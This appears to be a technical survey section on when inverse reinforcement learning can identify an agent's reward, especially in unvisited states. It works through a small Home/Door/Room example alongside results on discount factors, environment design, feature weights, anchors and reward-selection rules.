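Not knowing the reward for rain does no harm while the agent cannot affect how much rain it gets, but it matters if the agent can move somewhere drier. Rolland and colleagues give a separate condition under which an incompletely identified reward still predicts behaviour in a third environment.

### Two discount factors in the Home example

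When two agents act in the same environment and differ only in their discount factors, the test becomes simpler. The observer subtracts the transition matrix of every other action from that of the first and stacks the results. Identification up to a constant then requires a rank of $|S|-1$. The Home example has two actions in each state, so there is one difference to compute:

$$P_{\text{stay, back, left}}-P_{\text{go, open, right}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\1&0&-1\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

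with rows and columns in the order Home, Door, Room. Its rank is 2, which is $|S|-1$, so two discount factors are enough if the observer sees choices in all three states.

To see why, suppose some change to the rewards is undetectable at both discount factors, and that it changes the values by $w$ at $\gamma_1$ and by $\tilde w$ at $\gamma_2$. Then for every action $a$,

$$w-\tilde w=P_a(\gamma_1w-\gamma_2\tilde w).$$

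The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the expected value of $\gamma_1w-\gamma_2\tilde w$ at the next step must be the same for every action. Comparing staying with going shows that $\gamma_1w-\gamma_2\tilde w$ has the same value at Home and Door. Comparing turning back with opening the door shows that it has the same value at Home and Room. It is therefore a constant $c$, so $w-\tilde w$ equals $c$ too. Solving these two equations shows that $w$ and $\tilde w$ are both constant.

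The agents now have a temperature of 1 and the earlier rewards of 1 for staying, 0.5 for left and 0 for everything else. Their choices are as follows.

| Action | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| stay at Home | 86.5% | 79.1% |
| turn back at Door | 82.4% | 56.5% |
| go left in Room | 62.2% | 62.2% |

Both agents go left equally often because left and right lead to the same place, so future rewards don't affect the choice. Some reward always fits the behavior in a single environment, but a second setting also lets the observer test the model. If one agent went left 62% of the time and the other 70%, no shared reward could explain both.

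### When the recording stops at Door

Suppose next that the recording ends whenever an agent opens the door, so the observer never sees a choice in Room. The observer still has the map and knows that nothing leads out. Define

$$L=\log\big(e^{r(\text{left})}+e^{r(\text{right})}\big).$$

This is what each step in Room is worth to the agent, including the bonus for randomness. Since an agent in Room stays there, $V(\text{Room})=L+\gamma V(\text{Room})$, and so $V(\text{Room})=L/(1-\gamma)$. The policy formula for staying at Home similarly gives

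$$V(\text{Home})=\frac{r(\text{stay})-\log\pi(\text{stay}\mid\text{Home})}{1-\gamma}.$$

Putting both values into the log-odds at Door gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{back}\mid\text{Door})}{\pi(\text{open}\mid\text{Door})}=r(\text{back})-r(\text{open})+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big[r(\text{stay})-\log\pi(\text{stay}\mid\text{Home})-L\Big].$$

The fraction $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 9 for the first agent and 1 for the second. Writing $b$ for $r(\text{back})-r(\text{open})$, the observer has

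$$1.5404=b+9\,\big(r(\text{stay})+0.1452-L\big),$$
$$0.2603=b+\big(r(\text{stay})+0.2344-L\big).$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes $b$ and leaves $r(\text{stay})-L=0.026$. If staying is worth 1, then $L$ is 0.974, its true value. The second equation then gives $b=0$, and the log-odds at Home show that the rewards for going and turning back are each 1 lower than the reward for staying. The observer now knows all the rewards at Home and Door, and the value of Room, up to one shared constant, whereas a single discount factor would have left the value of Room unconstrained.

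The observer still doesn't know which way the agent would go in Room. Every pair of rewards with the same $L$ produces the same choices at Home and Door:

| Left | Right | $L$ | Chance of going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.974 | 62% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.974 | 38% |
| 0.281 | 0.281 | 0.974 | 50% |
| 0.972 | −5 | 0.974 | 99.7% |

Neither reward can exceed 0.974, but either one alone could be arbitrarily low. A third discount factor would only give the observer another equation for $L$.

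A change to where left and right lead can separate the two rewards. Suppose that in another environment left leads back to Home. Then

$$e^{V(\text{Room})}=e^{r(\text{left})+\gamma V(\text{Home})}+e^{r(\text{right})+\gamma V(\text{Room})}.$$

The observer can work out both values from choices at Home and Door, which gives a second linear equation for $e^{r(\text{left})}$ and $e^{r(\text{right})}$. Unless Home and Room have the same value, the two equations determine both rewards, even though nobody has seen the agent in Room. But this assumes that the agent knows where left leads, and that its choices in Room follow the same formula, at the same temperature, as elsewhere. The recordings can't confirm either assumption.

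To calculate $L$, the observer must know that Room has no exit. Otherwise, Room's values at the two discount factors would be separate unknowns, and the log-odds at Door would give two equations for three unknowns. The two agents must also share a reward, which is doubtful for two people who differ in patience and may differ in many other ways. Rolland and colleagues suggest that the observer could instead follow one agent whose environment changes over time, as often happens in economics and finance.

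A small error in a discount factor matters less here than it can with one environment, because the second agent's choices keep the learner from assuming an extreme value for Room. If the learner uses 0.91 when the true discount factor is 0.9, it estimates $L$ as 0.995 instead of 0.974.

Cao and colleagues warn that the settings must also differ enough that small estimation errors don't greatly change the solution to the equations. Suppose the log-probability that the first agent stays is off by 0.01. This error shifts $L$ by about 0.01 when the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but by about 0.1 when they are 0.9 and 0.89, although both pairs pass the rank test.

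### Using the time remaining

A single agent with a deadline can provide variation in horizon. Its last decision depends only on immediate rewards, while the decision one step earlier also depends on the value of the next state.

In a three-decision version of the Home example, the agent starts at Home with a discount factor of 0.9, a temperature of 1 and no reward after the last decision. If it is at Home for its last decision, it stays 73.1% of the time, so the log-odds of staying are 1, which is the reward for staying minus the reward for going. If it is at Home with two decisions left, it stays 82.6% of the time, and the log-odds are 1.558. The extra 0.558 is the discounted advantage of making the last decision at Home instead of Door. Dividing by 0.9 gives an undiscounted advantage of 0.62.

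The same comparison at Door shows that making the last decision at Home is worth 0.34 more than making it in Room. Together with the last choices in each state, these differences determine all six rewards up to a constant. If the recording stopped when the agent opened the door, the observer would again learn $L$ but not how it divides between left and right. Even if the recording continued, there would still be little data on Room, since only about 7% of runs get there in time for the agent to make a choice.

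*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) analyses tasks of this kind, where the reward stays the same throughout. For an entropy-regularised agent with deterministic transitions and a fixed starting state, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. The observer can therefore find the difference in total reward between any two trajectories, which Kim and colleagues call weak identifiability. Strong identifiability means finding the reward for each state-action pair up to a constant, which requires trajectories varied enough to separate the totals into individual rewards.

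An environment can be represented as a network, with a point for each state-action pair and a link wherever one pair can follow another. The network is coverable if there is some number of steps after which the agent could be at any point. When every point can be reached from every other, strong identifiability requires both weak identifiability and coverability, and the two are sufficient if the task lasts long enough.

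Suppose an agent has to switch between two rooms at every step. If 1 is added to every reward in the first room and $1/\gamma$ is subtracted from every reward in the second, the new rewards produce the same behaviour, so an observer can't tell them from the original ones. This is because all trajectories of the same length from the same start visit the rooms in the same order, so their discounted totals all change by the same amount. If the agent can stand still in either room, the order is no longer fixed and the observer can detect the change. Kim and colleagues therefore advise a neuroscientist who wants to know what a mouse values to build a maze where the mouse can stay put.

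Their result doesn't hold in every environment with random transitions. If every state is equally likely to come next whatever the agent does, the agent gains nothing by preferring one action to another. One state could be worth 10 more than the rest and the agent would still choose each action with equal probability, so we can't infer from its behaviour how much it values a state it can't make more or less likely.

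### Why every state must be accessible

Cao and colleagues extend this analysis to random transitions and to tasks with a known reward at the end. They also prove that observing an agent from one starting state can identify the reward up to a constant only if there is some number of steps after which the agent could be in any state. This condition, which they call full access, applies directly to unvisited states.

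The proof covers three ways access can fail. If no path leads from the start to some state, that state is unreachable and its rewards are arbitrary. If the agent can never return to the starting state, adding a constant to all the rewards there changes no decision, because the agent collects it once whatever it does. If the agent can return only after multiples of some number of steps greater than 1, the states form groups that it visits in a fixed cycle. Adding $c$ to the rewards in one group and subtracting $c/\gamma$ in the next has no effect on behaviour, as with the two rooms.

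Identification therefore requires that the agent can return to its starting state in numbers of steps with no common factor. It can then return in any sufficiently large number of steps, by a result from number theory. The agent can time its arrival at any state by first looping back to its start, so there is a single time at which it could be in any state.

Full access alone doesn't guarantee that the observer can identify the reward. Each possible sequence of actions gives a list of the expected discounted time the agent spends in each state. Cao and colleagues show that, given full access, the observer can identify the reward up to a constant exactly when there are as many linearly independent lists as states. The Home example meets this condition with three decisions, because staying at Home throughout, reaching Door at the end, and passing through Door into Room give three independent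 lists.

The theorem concerns states the agent cannot reach. In the example where the recording stops at Door, the agent can enter Room and sometimes does. Its choices at Door therefore depend on how much Room is worth, so the observer could recover $L$ without seeing any choices inside Room. If the door were locked in every setting, the observer could not recover $L$.

### Choosing the environments

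In the work discussed so far, the observer has to use whatever variation is available. Amin and Singh instead let an experimenter choose the environments. They assume that the agent is exactly optimal and that its rewards depend only on the state. They distinguish "experimental unidentifiability", which a well-chosen experiment can remove, from ambiguity about the reward's scale and zero point, which no experiment can remove.

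An experimenter who can create any transition model can find the best and worst states with a short procedure. To find the best state, the experimenter pairs up the states and builds an environment in which one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the paired state. The agent's choices show which state it prefers in every pair, so each environment halves the number of candidates. The experimenter finds the worst state in the same way.

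In each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there forever and taking a gamble that sends it permanently to either the best or the worst state. The experimenter adjusts the odds to find where the agent switches, which shows where the state's reward lies between the two extremes. Each further environment halves the uncertainty about every state's reward at once. With 100 states and a permitted error of 1% of the range, about 21 environments are enough.

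The low number depends on seeing the agent's whole policy in each environment. In the gambling stage, an agent either stays where it starts or moves permanently to the best or worst state, so one trajectory reveals the choice in only one of the other 98 states. An experimenter who sees only trajectories must start the agent in each of these states, which takes 98 runs per environment in that stage.

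Amin and Singh accept that such complete control is unrealistic. In a second version, the experimenter has a fixed list of environments and always picks the one that guarantees the largest reduction in the set of possible rewards. If $n$ well-chosen environments could achieve a certain reduction, this greedy method comes within $\varepsilon$ of that reduction using about $n\ln(V/\varepsilon)$ environments, where $V$ is the size of the original set.

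Mazes in which the experimenter can only move walls illustrate the idea. An agent takes the shortest route to a square $x$, sometimes passing through another square $y$. The observer can't tell whether the agent values $y$ or $y$ is just on the way. When walls make the trip to $x$ at least 11 steps long and the trip to $y$ at most 4, the agent goes to $y$ instead. The observer learns that $y$ is rewarding, and roughly how its reward compares with that of $x$. If a square isn't worth visiting in any of the mazes, the observer learns only that its reward is below some limit.

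Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the learner a more practical goal. A machine acts for a person in a series of tasks. The person's reward has one part that stays the same and another that depends on the task, and the machine tries to minimise how often it surprises the person by acting suboptimally. Under this measure, errors about the reward in some states don't count until a task makes those states relevant, when they may cause a surprise.

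Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build a similar idea into the choice of environments. Their learner has a probability distribution over rewards and selects the next environment by solving

$$\max_{p}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\Big[\max_{\pi'}J_p(\pi';R)-J_p(\pi;R)\Big],$$

where $J_p(\pi;R)$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in the environment with transition model $p$. The expression in brackets is how much a policy loses because the learner doesn't know the reward. The learner picks the environment where even its best policy is expected to lose most, and watches a demonstration there.

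In one of the mazes used by Kleine Buening and colleagues, three squares are goals and others contain lava. If the maze never changes, the expert always walks to the nearest goal, so the learner never finds out about the other two. By redesigning the maze twice, the learner located all three goals and most of the lava. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that if the expected loss falls to zero, the average of the remaining candidate rewards gives an optimal policy in every environment on the list.

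The learner doesn't try to learn the rewards of states that no optimal policy visits in any of those environments, and Kleine Buening and colleagues consider learning them a waste of demonstrations. This is sensible for training an agent to work in the listed environments. But if the expert can always walk around lava, the learner may never discover whether a lava square is worth −10 or −1,000. The difference would matter in a new maze where the only way to the goal crosses lava.

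### When more feedback doesn't help

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove that an observer cannot always make up for a lack of environments by collecting more kinds of feedback. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that a teacher can give unlimited feedback in one environment, including comparisons between any two trajectories possible there.

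Each comparison depends on how the two trajectories differ in their feature totals. Suppose a second environment allows some difference that no combination of differences from the first can reproduce. Then the weights can change in a way that affects no comparison in the first environment but, if the change is large enough, reverses one in the second. So a wrong reward can agree with all possible feedback from one environment and still give wrong answers in another. In the Home example with the door locked, no trajectory includes left or right, so the teacher's answers give no information about either, however many questions are asked.

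Larian and colleagues also provide an algorithm that first chooses environments that reveal different aspects of the reward, then chooses feedback within them. They tested it on simple grids and on mazes with lava, keeping 10 of 50 layouts of each type for testing. Rewards learned this way led to no loss on the unseen grids and almost none on the unseen mazes, while the same amount of randomly chosen feedback led to larger losses. When the feedback consisted of demonstrations, the algorithm needed an average of 4.3 grids or 5.5 mazes.

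These results are better than an outside observer should expect, because the teacher knows the true reward and uses it to choose what to show. The training and test layouts also come from the same source, and lava squares share features, so the learner can apply what it knows about one to all the others.

Comparisons can rank two inferior alternatives against each other, which demonstrations can't do. If the door is unlocked but the demonstrator always stays at Home, a teacher who knows the demonstrator's reward can still say whether opening the door and going left is better than opening the door and going right. That would settle the question about Room without anyone entering it, provided the stated preference matches what the demonstrator would do there.

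## Assumptions that assign rewards to unvisited states

A teacher who compares trajectories through Room provides information that the demonstrations lack, but most observers have no such teacher. Their software still assigns a reward to every state, including Room. When the demonstrator's choices don't determine that reward, it comes from an assumption about the form of the reward, a payoff the observer takes as known, or which compatible reward to prefer. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, see no general consensus on how to choose among compatible rewards, and Rolland and colleagues say that none of the popular selection rules guarantees the true reward.

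### Rewards that depend only on the state

Ng and Russell's first assumption, that rewards depend only on the state, lets an observer calculate a reward for Room without seeing any choices there. Suppose the agent from the two-discount-factor example has a temperature of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, and the recording again ends whenever it opens the door. If left and right have the same reward $R_R$ and both lead back to Room, the agent must choose each half the time. Each step in Room is then worth $R_R+\log 2$, including the bonus for randomness. Turning back and opening the door also have the same reward, so the only unknown in the earlier equation for the log-odds at Door is the gap between Home's reward and Room's, which is 0.72. If Home's reward is 1, Room's is 0.28, and a similar calculation gives −1.11 for Door. Without the assumption, the observer needed a second discount factor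 to learn anything about Room's value. Rolland and colleagues note more generally that if a state-only reward exists, observing one agent is enough to identify it under the same rank condition needed to identify an unrestricted reward from two discount factors.

The inferred reward reproduces every recorded choice but is wrong. The true rewards are 1 for staying, 0.5 for left and 0 for everything else, so there is no penalty at Door. The agent loses the reward of 1 when it leaves Home, but a state-only reward gives it 1 whether it stays or leaves. To match how seldom the agent leaves, the inferred reward must cancel that 1 by subtracting 1.11 at Door, where the larger number makes up for discounting. Under the inferred reward, the agent would go left in Room half the time, while the true figure is 62%. About 130 recorded choices in Room would usually be enough to reveal this error, but more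 choices at Home and Door never would, because a state-only reward can match any pair of log-odds there.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed when the restriction succeeds. They call two states linked if some state can lead to either in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. If the true reward is state-only, transitions are deterministic and all states are linked, then any state-only reward that reproduces an entropy-regularised agent's policy equals the true one up to a constant. The difference between two such rewards must be potential shaping by some function $f$ of the state. This difference can't depend on the action, so every action in a state must lead to the same expected $f$. Since transitions are deterministic, $f$ is equal in all the states that can come next, and because all states are linked,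 it is equal everywhere. Home, Door and Room are all linked, since Home leads to Home or Door and Door leads to Home or Room.

When transitions are random, the argument needs another condition, because $f$ can vary and still have the same average under different actions. For example, one action might lead to a state where $f$ is 1, and another to states where $f$ is 0 or 2 with equal probability. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, therefore assumes that only constant functions have equal averages under all actions. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead uses a condition on the rank of the transition matrix as the discount factor approaches 1.

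Fu and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm. A classifier learns to tell the demonstrator's transitions from those of a learning agent, while the agent trains to fool it. The classifier scores each transition by $g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$, where $g$ is meant to recover the reward and $h$ to absorb the shaping. In one test, a wall forced the agent to reach its goal around the left side of a maze during training and around the right side afterwards. Only the version whose reward depended on the state alone reached the goal consistently. Methods that let the reward depend on actions had learned to reward the old path, which the wall now blocked. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot had to run after losing the use of two legs. Training on the inferred reward gave a score of 130.3, compared with 315.5 for the true reward and −58.8 for a policy copied from the intact robot.

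These results showed good transfer to new dynamics in tasks where the aim was to reach a destination, but they depended on transitions through the relevant states. As Kang points out, if no recorded transition starts in a state, nothing constrains $g$ there. The recording that stops at Door contains transitions into Room but none out of it, so the algorithm would not determine Room's reward. The figure of 0.28 came from combining the restriction with a map showing that Room has no exit.

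### Features that carry a weight into new states

Another common restriction makes the reward a weighted sum of known features. A weight learned in visited states then applies wherever the feature occurs.

Suppose someone locks the door before the recording starts. At Door, the agent can turn back or try the handle, which leaves it where it is. Its reward is $w$ times the heat it feels. Home has a fire that warms the agent only if it stays, so staying has heat 1 and every other action has heat 0. With the same temperature and discount factor, the choices satisfy

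$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{stay}\mid\text{Home})}{\pi(\text{go}\mid\text{Home})}=w+0.9\,[V(\text{Home})-V(\text{Door})],$$

$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{back}\mid\text{Door})}{\pi(\text{handle}\mid\text{Door})}=0.9\,[V(\text{Home})-V(\text{Door})].$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives $w$. If the agent stays on 84.4% of its visits to Home and turns back on 66.5% of its visits to Door, the log-odds are 1.686 and 0.686, and $w$ is 1. The recording can also be used as a check, because the same $w$ has to fit both log-odds. If the agent instead turned back on 80% of its visits to Door, no value of $w$ would fit both.

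Now someone unlocks the door. Room has a similar fire at its left end and none at its right. Both actions lead back to Room, so the log-odds of going left equal $w$, and the observer predicts that the agent goes left 73% of the time. This prediction requires no observations of the agent in Room, but it assumes that the agent values heat there as it does at Home.

Suppose the left end is also damp, and nothing in the recording was. Let $u$ be the weight on damp.

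| Weight on damp | Reward for left | Chance of going left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 0 | 1 | 73% |
| −1 | 0 | 50% |
| −5 | −4 | 2% |

Every row fits the recording equally well, because damp adds nothing to any recorded reward, whatever its weight. The weight would also be undetermined if everything in the recording had been equally damp, since damp would then add the same constant to every reward. The observer also can't separate the weights of two features that always occur together. If every fire the agent has seen gave both heat and light, the observer can infer only the sum of the two weights from the agent's choices, and can't tell how much the agent would like a stove that gives heat without light.

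Rolland and colleagues give a general test for two agents that share a reward and act in different settings. They take the matrix described earlier, which has a column for each state's value in each setting, and add a column for each of the $d$ features. If some combination of features gives every action the same non-zero reward, the observer can identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is $2|S|+d-1$. If no combination does, the observer can identify the reward completely, including the constant, if the rank is $2|S|+d$. The heat example falls under the second case, which is why it gave $w=1$ with no unknown constant.

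The theorem assumes that the observer knows both policies in every state. Without the rows for Room, the column for damp contains only zeros, and the matrix can't have the required rank. Leaving damp off the list would restore the rank, but that assumes its weight is zero.

### Lava that the designer forgot

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment on this kind of missing feature in *Inverse Reward Design*. A designer writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target over dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which the designer never considered. It uses the written reward, rather than demonstrations, as evidence of what the designer wanted. This inference assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment.

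Let $\tilde\phi$ be the feature totals the robot expects to collect in training if it follows the written weights $\tilde w$, and let $\beta$ measure how good the designer is at writing rewards. The probability that the true weights are $w$ is then

$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp(\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w),$$

where $Z(w)$ adds up the numerator over all the rewards the designer could have written, and the prior $P(w)$ is the probability the robot gave to $w$ beforehand. No training path crosses lava, so the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero, and so is the corresponding entry for every other reward the designer could have written. The lava weight therefore cancels out of the fraction. For given values of the other weights, the robot's beliefs about lava are the same as before it read the reward.

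The robot then draws a sample of possible weights from $P(w\mid\tilde w)$ and looks for a path that does well even under the worst of them. On test maps with 5% lava, a robot that took the written reward literally would drive straight through the lava, while the cautious robot went around it. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numerical readings for each square. The cautious robot still avoided lava when the designer had fitted the reward directly to those readings, but all the methods did worse when the designer had based the reward on a classifier that sorted squares into known terrain types. In another test, two sensors, like those for heat and light, agreed throughout training but disagreed about lava. The cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

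The robot avoided lava because its prior gave some probability to lava being terrible and its planning rule optimized for the worst case. It had no evidence that lava was bad, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), makes the dependence on the prior explicit. Its only assumption about the space of true rewards is that the robot has a prior over it and can approximately update that prior.

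A planner that prepares for the worst also needs a reference point for measuring rewards. In the damp example, suppose $u$ lies between −5 and 1. Going left is worth between −4 and 2 per step and going right is worth 0, so a cautious planner goes right. But behaviour doesn't determine the zero of the reward scale, so the planner could equally well measure rewards relative to going left. Left is then worth 0 and right is worth between −2 and 4, so the planner goes left. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points and got the best results by measuring rewards relative to the average path in training. They suspect this worked because their test maps closely resembled the training maps, and they expect the best reference point to vary.

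### Rewards that seldom change or combine a few patterns

Shehab and colleagues study rewards that may vary over time, which adds a new set of unknowns at every step. They consider two assumptions that reduce the number of unknowns, one of which is that the reward changes as rarely as possible. Their algorithm starts at the end of the task, finds the longest final stretch that a single reward can explain, and then repeats this on the steps before it. They prove that this finds the fewest possible changes.

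The other assumption is that the rewards at different times are all mixtures of a few patterns, so a matrix whose columns each hold the rewards for one time step has low rank. Finding the lowest rank is hard, so the method minimises the nuclear norm (the sum of the matrix's singular values), which tends to give a low rank.

Either assumption lets an observer use information from one time at another. If the agent enters Room only early in the task, an observer who assumes a constant reward can apply what they learn from those visits to later steps. But neither assumption helps with a state the agent can never enter. A constant reward of any size there adds no changes, and minimising the nuclear norm allows the reward to be zero.

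With little data, a preference for simple rewards can hide real changes in the reward. In a simulated five-by-five grid, the reward changed five times over 50 steps. The algorithm found all five changes from 8 million trajectories, but only 1.1 on average from 200,000. In a separate experiment, the researchers inferred low-rank rewards and tested them in grids with added barriers or sticky squares. The resulting policies predicted the behavior of an agent with the true reward almost as well as the true policy did, and better than two rival methods. But the learner had started with the agent's complete policy in the original grid, so the experiment tested new dynamics rather than unvisited states.

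### A known payoff in every state

By contrast, economists who study dynamic discrete choice usually choose one action in each state, called the anchor, and fix its payoff in advance. Kang traces this practice to Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002). In Rust's model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the economist specifies the cost of a new engine rather than estimating it from the choices.

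Let $a_s$ be the anchor in state $s$, with a payoff of zero, and let the temperature be 1. The policy formula for an entropy-regularised agent becomes

$$V(s)=\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a_s)\,V(s')-\log\pi(a_s\mid s).$$

This is the value equation of an agent that always takes the anchor action and receives a reward of $-\log\pi(a_s\mid s)$ each time. The observer knows every term except $V$, and the equation has only one solution because $\gamma<1$. Substituting $V$ into the formula of Cao and colleagues gives the reward for every action.

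In the example with the unlocked door and the original rewards, if the observer sees choices in all three states and uses go, back and right as anchors, this procedure recovers the true rewards, because those three actions have a true reward of 0. If the observer instead uses staying as the anchor at Home, the procedure assigns a reward of 0 to staying, −1.9 to going and −9 to opening the door. These rewards imply exactly the same behaviour as the true ones.

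Setting the anchor's payoff to zero in every state assumes that its true payoff is the same in every state, since only a shift common to all rewards is harmless. Kang calls the anchor a normalisation, not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which policies the model can fit in the original environment. But some predictions about a changed environment depend on the assumption. It is most credible when the observer can look up the anchor's price, or when the anchor takes the agent out of the problem to an alternative of known value. It fails if the anchor's payoff varies between states in a way the observer doesn't know, for example if replacing an engine costs more at a busy depot.

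In an unvisited state, the choice of anchor affects predictions even in the original environment. Suppose the recording again stops when the agent opens the door. Going and turning back only move the agent between Home and Door, so the observer can use them as anchors to find that Home is worth 11.45 and Door 10.50. The choices at Door then give

$$r(\text{open})+0.9\,V(\text{Room})=8.77.$$

To separate the two terms, the observer could assume that opening the door has a reward of 0, which gives Room a value of 9.74. Anchoring one action's reward in Room at 0 then determines the other's. If right has a reward of 0, left must have a reward of 0.5, and the agent goes left 62% of the time. If left has a reward of 0, right must have a reward of 0.5, and the agent goes left 38% of the time. Switching anchors at Home doesn't change any prediction about the original environment, but switching them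 in Room reverses which action the agent is predicted to take more often.

Kang compares the anchor with the adversarial method of Fu and colleagues. With deterministic transitions and perfect training, its classifier's score equals the logarithm of the demonstrator's choice probability, which economists estimate directly from the choices. Either way, the observer must still separate the immediate reward from future value. The adversarial method can do this if the reward is state-only, transitions are deterministic, the states are linked and covered by data, and training is perfect. Anchors require known payoffs instead of these conditions. Kang favours anchors because they identify rewards for state-action pairs directly, although only on the demonstrator's support.

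### Rules for choosing among compatible rewards

An observer can use a rule to choose among all the compatible rewards, as Ng and Russell did with their margin, instead of restricting the reward in advance.

Maximum-entropy IRL chooses the reward that makes the recorded trajectories most likely, assuming an entropy-regularised agent. To improve the fit, the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weight of each feature in proportion to

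$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{record}}[F]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[F],$$

where $F$ is the feature's total along a trajectory. The first average comes from the recording and the second from an agent with the current weights. If the door was locked, damp is zero in both averages, so its weight stays at whatever number the programmer started with. If the door was open and the agent never went in, the first average is zero and the second is positive, so every adjustment lowers the weight. It would fall forever unless the programmer stops the algorithm or adds a penalty on large weights. Avoiding an available option is evidence of dislike, so the direction is reasonable, but the final size of the weight depends on when the programmer stops or how strong the penalty is.

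Bayesian methods keep a probability for every reward. After seeing data $D$, the odds between two rewards are

$$\frac{P(r_1\mid D)}{P(r_2\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid r_1)}{P(D\mid r_2)}\cdot\frac{P(r_1)}{P(r_2)}.$$

If the two rewards imply the same behaviour, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds stay at their prior value no matter how long the recording is. If the demonstrator is exactly optimal, the data rule out any value for Room above the ceiling and leave the relative probabilities of the values below it unchanged.

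A prior can still let evidence about one state affect beliefs about another. Suppose the rewards at Home and in Room have a joint normal prior, with means of 0, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If the observer learns that Home's reward is 1, the estimate for Room rises to 0.8 and its standard deviation falls to 0.6. With no correlation, the estimate would stay at 0 and the standard deviation at 1. Data from Home can't show which correlation is right. An advantage of the Bayesian approach is that the observer has to state this assumption, and the result includes the remaining uncertainty about Room.

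*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* studies a least-squares rule that chooses the compatible reward with the smallest average square. The average weights each state-action pair by how often the demonstrator visits it in the long run, and the paper's error bounds use the same weights. A pair the demonstrator never reaches has weight zero, so an error there does not count, however large. The paper describes the rule as a way to select a representative reward, not to remove the ambiguity.

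Pessimism, as in the algorithm of Zhao and colleagues, helps keep a machine in familiar states but predicts the demonstrator's behavior poorly. Assigning Room a very low reward as a precaution gives no reason to expect the demonstrator to hurry out of it.

### Planning over a shorter horizon

Some researchers also change the discount factor used for learning. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a learner with few demonstrations should plan less far ahead than the demonstrator did. Let $\gamma_0$ be the demonstrator's discount factor, $\hat\gamma$ a smaller one that the learner uses, and $N$ the number of recorded state-action pairs. They bound the value lost by following the learned policy by

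$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\ln\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{\delta}}+\frac{\gamma_0-\hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}R_{\max},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal at $\hat\gamma$. The first term is the error from having too little data, which grows with $\hat\gamma$. The second is the cost of being short-sighted, which shrinks as $\hat\gamma$ approaches $\gamma_0$. An intermediate value may therefore do best.

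The theory of Xu and colleagues has a gap. They say that $|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|$, the number of policies that are optimal for some allowed reward, grows with the discount factor, starting from a single policy at zero. But for any deterministic policy, a reward of 1 for the policy's action in each state and 0 for the others meets their conditions and makes that policy optimal at every discount factor. A shorter horizon can therefore reduce the number of policies only if the reward has a more restricted form.

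The experiments support the practical advice better than the counting argument does. Xu and colleagues tested two algorithms on four kinds of grid problem in which the demonstrator's discount factor was 0.99. In all four, the learner did best with a lower discount factor, whatever the amount of data. They could also find a good discount factor without knowing the true reward. To do this, they fitted rewards to 80% of the recorded state-action pairs at 20 different discount factors and checked which resulting policy best predicted the remaining 20%.

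This is compatible with the proof by Skalse and Abate that a tiny error in the discount factor can ruin an inferred reward. Xu and colleagues use each reward with the discount factor they learned it under, while the proof concerns a reward learned under one discount factor and used with another.

Assuming a shorter horizon doesn't determine the reward in Room. For the optimal demonstrator that stays at Home, lowering the assumed discount factor from 0.9 to 0.5 only raises the upper bound on Room's reward from 1.235 to 4 per step. The experiments also assumed that every state was reachable from every other, so the algorithms could spread information from observed states to the rest.

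### Can the observer test the assumption?

The best argument for such assumptions is that nobody can generalize without them. A finite set of observations never determines what happens in a case it leaves out. A doctor who prescribes a drug to a new patient assumes that the patient resembles those in the trial, and an observer who carries the weight on heat from Home to Room makes the same kind of assumption. Without it, the observer can at best put an upper limit on Room's value, and can't make any prediction about left and right. Engineers also often know something about the demonstrator that isn't in the recording, such as that a delivery driver cares about time and fuel.

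The objection to such an assumption is that the observer can't test it on unvisited states. The usual check is to hide some of the data, fit the reward to the rest, and see whether it predicts the hidden choices. Xu and colleagues chose their discount factor this way. But the hidden choices also come from visited states, which are not a random sample of all states because the demonstrator went only where it could and was willing to go. If a driver always keeps to roads, a reward fitted to half of the trips may predict the other half perfectly, whatever value it gives to driving into a river.

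The doctor can find out later whether the drug worked, but an observer of the demonstrator never sees a reward, and sees what the demonstrator chooses in Room only if someone puts the demonstrator there.

This objection is stronger against some assumptions than others. The weight on heat had to fit two log-odds, so the recording could have shown it was wrong. It fit both, which is some reason to trust it where only heat matters. The state-only reward could have matched any choices at Home and Door, so its perfect fit was no evidence for it, and the prior on lava was never tested.

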